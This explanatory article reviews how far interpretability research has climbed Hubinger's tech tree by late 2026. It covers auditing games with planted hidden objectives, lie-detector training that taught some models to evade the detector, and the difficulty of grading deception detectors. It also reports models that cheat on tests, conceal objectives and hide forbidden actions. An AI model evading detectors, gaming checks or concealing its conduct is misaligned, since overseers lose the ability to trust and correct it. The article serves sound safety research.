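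Another commenter asked whether AI could provide a shortcut from level 1 to level 4, or from level 2 to level 5. Developers might train a helper network to imitate people using interpretability tools, then run it over every part of the model or every step of training. Kirk answered that this assumes all the parts are about equally hard to interpret, so that people lack only the time to get through them. If the parts that matter for worst-case questions are much harder, a network trained to copy people on the easier parts probably won't interpret the hard ones correctly.

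The commenter had also suggested a version that doesn't rely on imitation, in which developers give the helper access to the model's weights and reward it for producing evidence of an unwanted property. Kirk's answer doesn't apply to this version, since the helper could learn to find things that no person would. But developers would still have to judge whether the evidence was good, and a helper that found nothing might have missed a property that was there.

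### The tree as a case against interpretability

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), the most prominent critic to use the tree, argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that detecting deception was the main motive for interpretability research and that it was out of reach. By his reading of the tree, only levels 7 and 8 offered any way to combat deception, while the field had reached only level 2 and had already produced negative results at level 4.

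The claim about levels 7 and 8 is true of detecting deception in a model that already has it. But it leaves out precursor checking at level 6, which Hubinger hopes could prevent deception without the harder tools of level 7. In 2023, however, level 6 was still a long way off and nobody had identified a suitable precursor. Segerie also lists some generally accepted prerequisites of deception, such as long-term goals and awareness of being in training, and presents monitoring them as an alternative to relying on interpretability.

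Researchers had "reached level 2" only in the sense that they had made progress on it. They hadn't solved it, or even level 1. Hubinger expected work on different levels to overlap, so the highest level with any results is a poor measure of the field's progress.

Segerie argued more broadly that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He also argued against trying to make a model safe by listing all its features and looking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous model or to one that is good at recognising danger. This is also a problem for level 4, since developers would still have to know which properties to look for.

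Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed in a reply to Segerie. He thought Segerie was judging new science the wrong way, because breakthroughs make things possible that are very hard to imagine beforehand. Nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical value. Ngo thought people in alignment reason backwards too much from the end they want and don't look enough for research that gives useful feedback now. He considered interpretability clearly the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, though he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it.

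Ngo's argument weakens the objection that level 1 is too far from level 7 to be worth pursuing. It also counts somewhat against using the tree as a plan, since Hubinger too reasons backwards from what alignment would need. But it isn't enough to decide how many people should work on interpretability. Segerie had already heard the comparison with astronomy from friends and found it too general, and the same comparison would support almost any basic research.

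In LessWrong's later review of posts from 2023, Segerie reassessed his own. He now thought "out of reach" was a little too strong, mainly because methods for splitting a model's activity into separate features had worked better than he expected. He still thought auditing for deception was much simpler without interpretability, and noted that the first major audits had relied on prompting models and watching their behaviour. By 2025 some people in the field had also expressed doubts, including in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*.

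A LessWrong reviewer of the tech tree thought that further interpretability research was not a great use of most researchers' time, but had still linked to the post several times. Many people were trying to enter alignment through interpretability, and the tree gave them places to start, connected the work to specific risks and showed how far the field was from many of its important targets.

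## How far up the tree had research got by late 2026?

By December 2026, researchers had results relevant to levels 1 to 4 of Hubinger's tree but had not solved any of those levels by his standards. At level 7, they still lacked a good way to test whether a deception detector worked. The researchers didn't grade their studies by his levels, so matching the studies to the tree is a matter of interpretation.

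### Level 1: explaining one answer at a time

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a stand-in for parts of the model, made of far more units, called features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing. For a given prompt, they could then diagram which features had influenced which others on the way to the answer.

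When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which led it to answer "Austin". The researchers then replaced the Texas activity in the real model with activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". They needed this second step because a stand-in model can reach the right answer by a different route from the original. They also found that when the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it often represented candidate rhymes before it began the second line. This is a very short-range form of planning, and Hubinger's precursor checks would look for planning.

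The method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even those explanations captured only a small part of what the model was doing. This falls short of Level 1, which requires an explanation of most of the important parts of most models.

A newer tool from the same team, the Jacobian lens, gives up some detail for speed. It shows which concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. A Jacobian records how small changes in one set of numbers would change another, and the lens averages many of them, taken at different positions in text. Some positions give very noisy results that spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the model's activity into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each one and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests it was more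 reliable at showing the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning, though the team asks readers to treat such updates as preliminary. The lens can show that a model is representing Texas, but not how it got there from Dallas, which is what level 1 is about.

### Level 2: when features form, and why

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), Xuyang Ge and colleagues compared saved versions of a language model from different points in its training. They used a crosscoder, which finds features that several versions share, to track how each feature strengthened or faded. Most features began to form around a particular point in training, and more complex ones formed later.

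This shows when features form. Level 2 also requires knowing what in the data or the loss caused them, which the 2023 experiments on the word "war" tried to find for single neurons. Such causes now matter in practice because, according to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's models have since attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. The interpretability team now spends much of its effort on tracing such behaviour to its causes. Many of these investigations depend on working out what the model was "thinking" when it acted. That is closer to level 1, and the developers would still have to find out which part of training made the model think that way.

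### Level 3: training on a detector

Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave came close to directly testing level 3 in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). They built a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity and used its output to choose which answers to train the model to prefer. This training penalised lies the detector caught and rewarded those it missed. They wanted to know whether the model would become honest or just learn to evade the detector.

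In some runs the model learned to evade the detector and lied more than 85 per cent of the time. The model became honest when the detector caught a large enough share of lies to begin with, or when the training kept the model close to its original behaviour.

Hubinger expected level 3 to require level 2's understanding of training, so that developers could tell whether a model had really improved or had only learned to fool the tool. Cundy and Gleave got honest models in some conditions without that understanding, which is mild evidence against a strict requirement. But they could tell the honest models from the evasive ones only because they already knew which answers were lies. Developers who rely on a detector because they don't know this would see the same good readings from both. The experiment therefore doesn't undermine Hubinger's main reason for making level 3 depend on level 2.

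Anthropic's work on persona vectors, also from 2025, gets some of the benefit of level 3 while avoiding the problem. Runjin Chen and colleagues had models answer questions while showing a trait, such as sycophancy, and again while avoiding it. They used the average difference in internal activity as a direction representing the trait. They then added this direction throughout training on data that would normally make a model sycophantic. Because the added direction already supplied the trait, training did less to instil it, and the model was less sycophantic than it would otherwise have been once they stopped adding the direction. The model wasn't rewarded for a good reading, so training put less pressure on it to distort the reading. For the same reason, this result doesn't show that the tool is robust to training in Hubinger's sense.

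### Level 4: finding what somebody has planted

Hubinger recommended auditing games as the way to work on level 4, and researchers have taken up the idea. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. The model exploited flaws in the automated scoring systems that developers use in training, and concealed that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it.

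The successful teams used interpretability, but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke the model into revealing itself. One game with four teams can't show how much each method contributed to their success. The game also can't be repeated with the same people, since they now know the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which could play the game thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. These included subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of instilling it with two ways of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models in total. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.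 It ended each attempt with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent and did not use the model's internals. A second AI wrote many varied openings, the target model continued them as plain text, and the agent read the results. Interpretability tools did worse. On the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, five such tools raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with no extra tool.

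In one case the agent, using conversation alone, found a model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. A tool that splits the model's activity into features identified several related to regulation and criticism of government. The agent succeeded in 8 attempts with this hint and in 15 with the plain-text method.

The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence from the tools. One model it investigated cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The feature tool pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is close to the answer, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger agent might do better, and much stronger ones were available by late 2026. So the low scores are partly due to the agent and shouldn't count entirely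 against interpretability.

### Why an empty search proves so little

Even a perfect score in these games would fall short of level 4. In Hubinger's scheme, the worst case differs from the best case in requiring an auditor to say correctly when a model has nothing to find. AuditBench can't measure how often an auditor would do that, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent always has to make ten guesses.

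Some invented figures show how far an empty search should reassure anyone. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden behaviour of the kind in AuditBench, that an audit finds it 58 per cent of the time when it is there, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has such a behaviour anyway is

`(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 0.045`

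The search has cut the risk from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. For the hardest group of models, where the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent, the same calculation gives a risk of nearly 8 per cent. These reductions are useful, but they are far from establishing that the behaviour exists nowhere in the model.

The calculation also assumes that behaviours arising by accident are as easy to find as planted ones, but they may be harder. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their kind of narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a flaw that emerged throughout training might be spread more widely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a more recent study of how well tools help to predict a model's behaviour, treats as an open question whether success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

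None of the AuditBench models is deceptive in Hubinger's sense, as far as anyone knows. They deny their behaviour because somebody trained them to.

### Level 7: nobody can grade the detector

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive and others they know to be honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such examples don't yet exist. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to bring about some outcome. This is somewhat broader than Hubinger's term, but it covers the models he worries about. All three work at Google DeepMind, and they cite Hubinger among the many people who had named deception detection as a main purpose of interpretability.

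The first difficulty is telling strategic deception from reflex. A poker player bluffs to change what opponents believe, whereas an opossum that plays dead misleads predators without any such plan. Some language model behaviour could be either. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities and penalising it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it may just have learned a habit of writing harshly about some people.

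Role-play also makes lie detectors hard to test. A widely used honesty test tells a model that it is a secret service agent concealing a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied as required, but it also described itself snapping to attention with adrenaline in its veins, so it seems to have been writing fiction. When researchers asked Gemini who would be most likely to write prompts like these, it very often named an AI safety researcher. If a detector doesn't flag such a response, nobody can tell whether it missed a lie or correctly ignored a story.

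Prompts can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If Gemini does believe it is Qwen, it is being honest when it says so.

The researchers considered several ways round these problems and thought none was enough alone. The most practical is to label responses using the reasoning that models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is clear. But this method labels any deception the model doesn't write down as honest, so a detector could score perfectly by spotting written plans and still miss the cases that matter most. This problem has probably got worse since. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out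 its reasoning.

Another approach is to plant a false belief in a model and train it to hide the belief. Researchers would normally check that the planting had worked by seeing whether the model acted on the belief, but the better the model hides it, the less evidence they have. They could also train a detector on simple lies and hope that it works on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues argue that developers couldn't tell whether this had worked, though they don't claim that it would fail. Developers would need to know before they took an expensive step, such as withdrawing a model, based on the detector alone.

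Real incidents may eventually supply better examples. When an agent takes a forbidden action and then hides it, its actions are better evidence of what it believed than its statements are. But each incident could have many explanations, so somebody has to investigate it before using it as a labelled example.

This is in addition to the reliance problem that Hubinger saw at levels 4 and 5. If Smith and colleagues are right, developers who built a level 7 tool would have trouble telling that they had.

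### One safeguard among several, or full understanding?

Nanda had drawn a more general conclusion in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025). He no longer expected interpretability to give high confidence that a powerful system was safe. The tools leave part of every model unexplained, so they can't rule out something bad in that part, and a capable system might learn to evade them. He thought behavioural testing was unlikely to give high confidence either. But he still considered interpretability worth having, because a safeguard that misses a lot is still valuable if it catches some of what the others miss.

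By December 2025, his team had therefore moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving particular safety problems and measuring the results (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). In a talk at about the same time, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described choosing tasks that researchers can test on today's models.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, gave the best answer to this view a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argued that when two explanations of a model predict the same behaviour, such as that it is honest and that it is scheming, only knowledge of the mechanism can tell them apart. Gao compared this to using a proper debugger instead of scattering print statements through a program. Gao's group had made some progress by training small language models in which most of the weights were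 zero, and found that their circuits were much simpler than those in ordinary models. Training models this way is a form of the architectural transparency that Hubinger left out of the tree. The group also reported that it was hard to make such models larger while keeping them easy to understand.

Gao shows that full understanding would be very valuable, which Nanda doesn't deny, but not that anyone can reach it in time. Nanda's case is stronger on the evidence so far, since a method that explains a quarter of prompts can't support a claim about a whole model. But his case depends on the limits of current tools, and it would weaken if someone made large models as readable as Gao's small ones.

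Anthropic's team has since moved in Nanda's direction. For years its main aim was to understand models fully by breaking them into parts. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that its priorities had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason, which bears on the AuditBench results, is that as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, methods that rely on their outputs and written reasoning may catch less. Tools that look inside models may then become more necessary, even if they are weaker today. Some researchers still aim for full understanding, and Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* page, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 people work full-time on taking models apart in this way.

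### Could a leading developer rule out misalignment?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, claims that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without the company's knowledge is very unlikely. This sounds like an answer to a level 4 or level 7 question. Anthropic bases the claim on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, the current models' training, and its tests of the finished models. It judges that each of these makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. A model that understood its situation well enough to behave well during training and testing might undermine several of them at once.

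Anthropic says that the expected harm is low from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, like that of Hubinger's model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048. It acknowledges as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

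The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. A deeper review might have found better or worse evidence. Still, Anthropic, which has one of the leading interpretability teams, had not satisfied its reviewers that its models were free of misalignment. The reassurance they did accept will weaken as models become more capable.

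Hubinger was one of two internal reviewers of a forerunner, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". A month later, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger wrote that most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about future ones. Neither judgement is a reason to reorder the levels. But if he is right about current models, researchers have some time to try level 4 tools on systems that probably aren't working against them.
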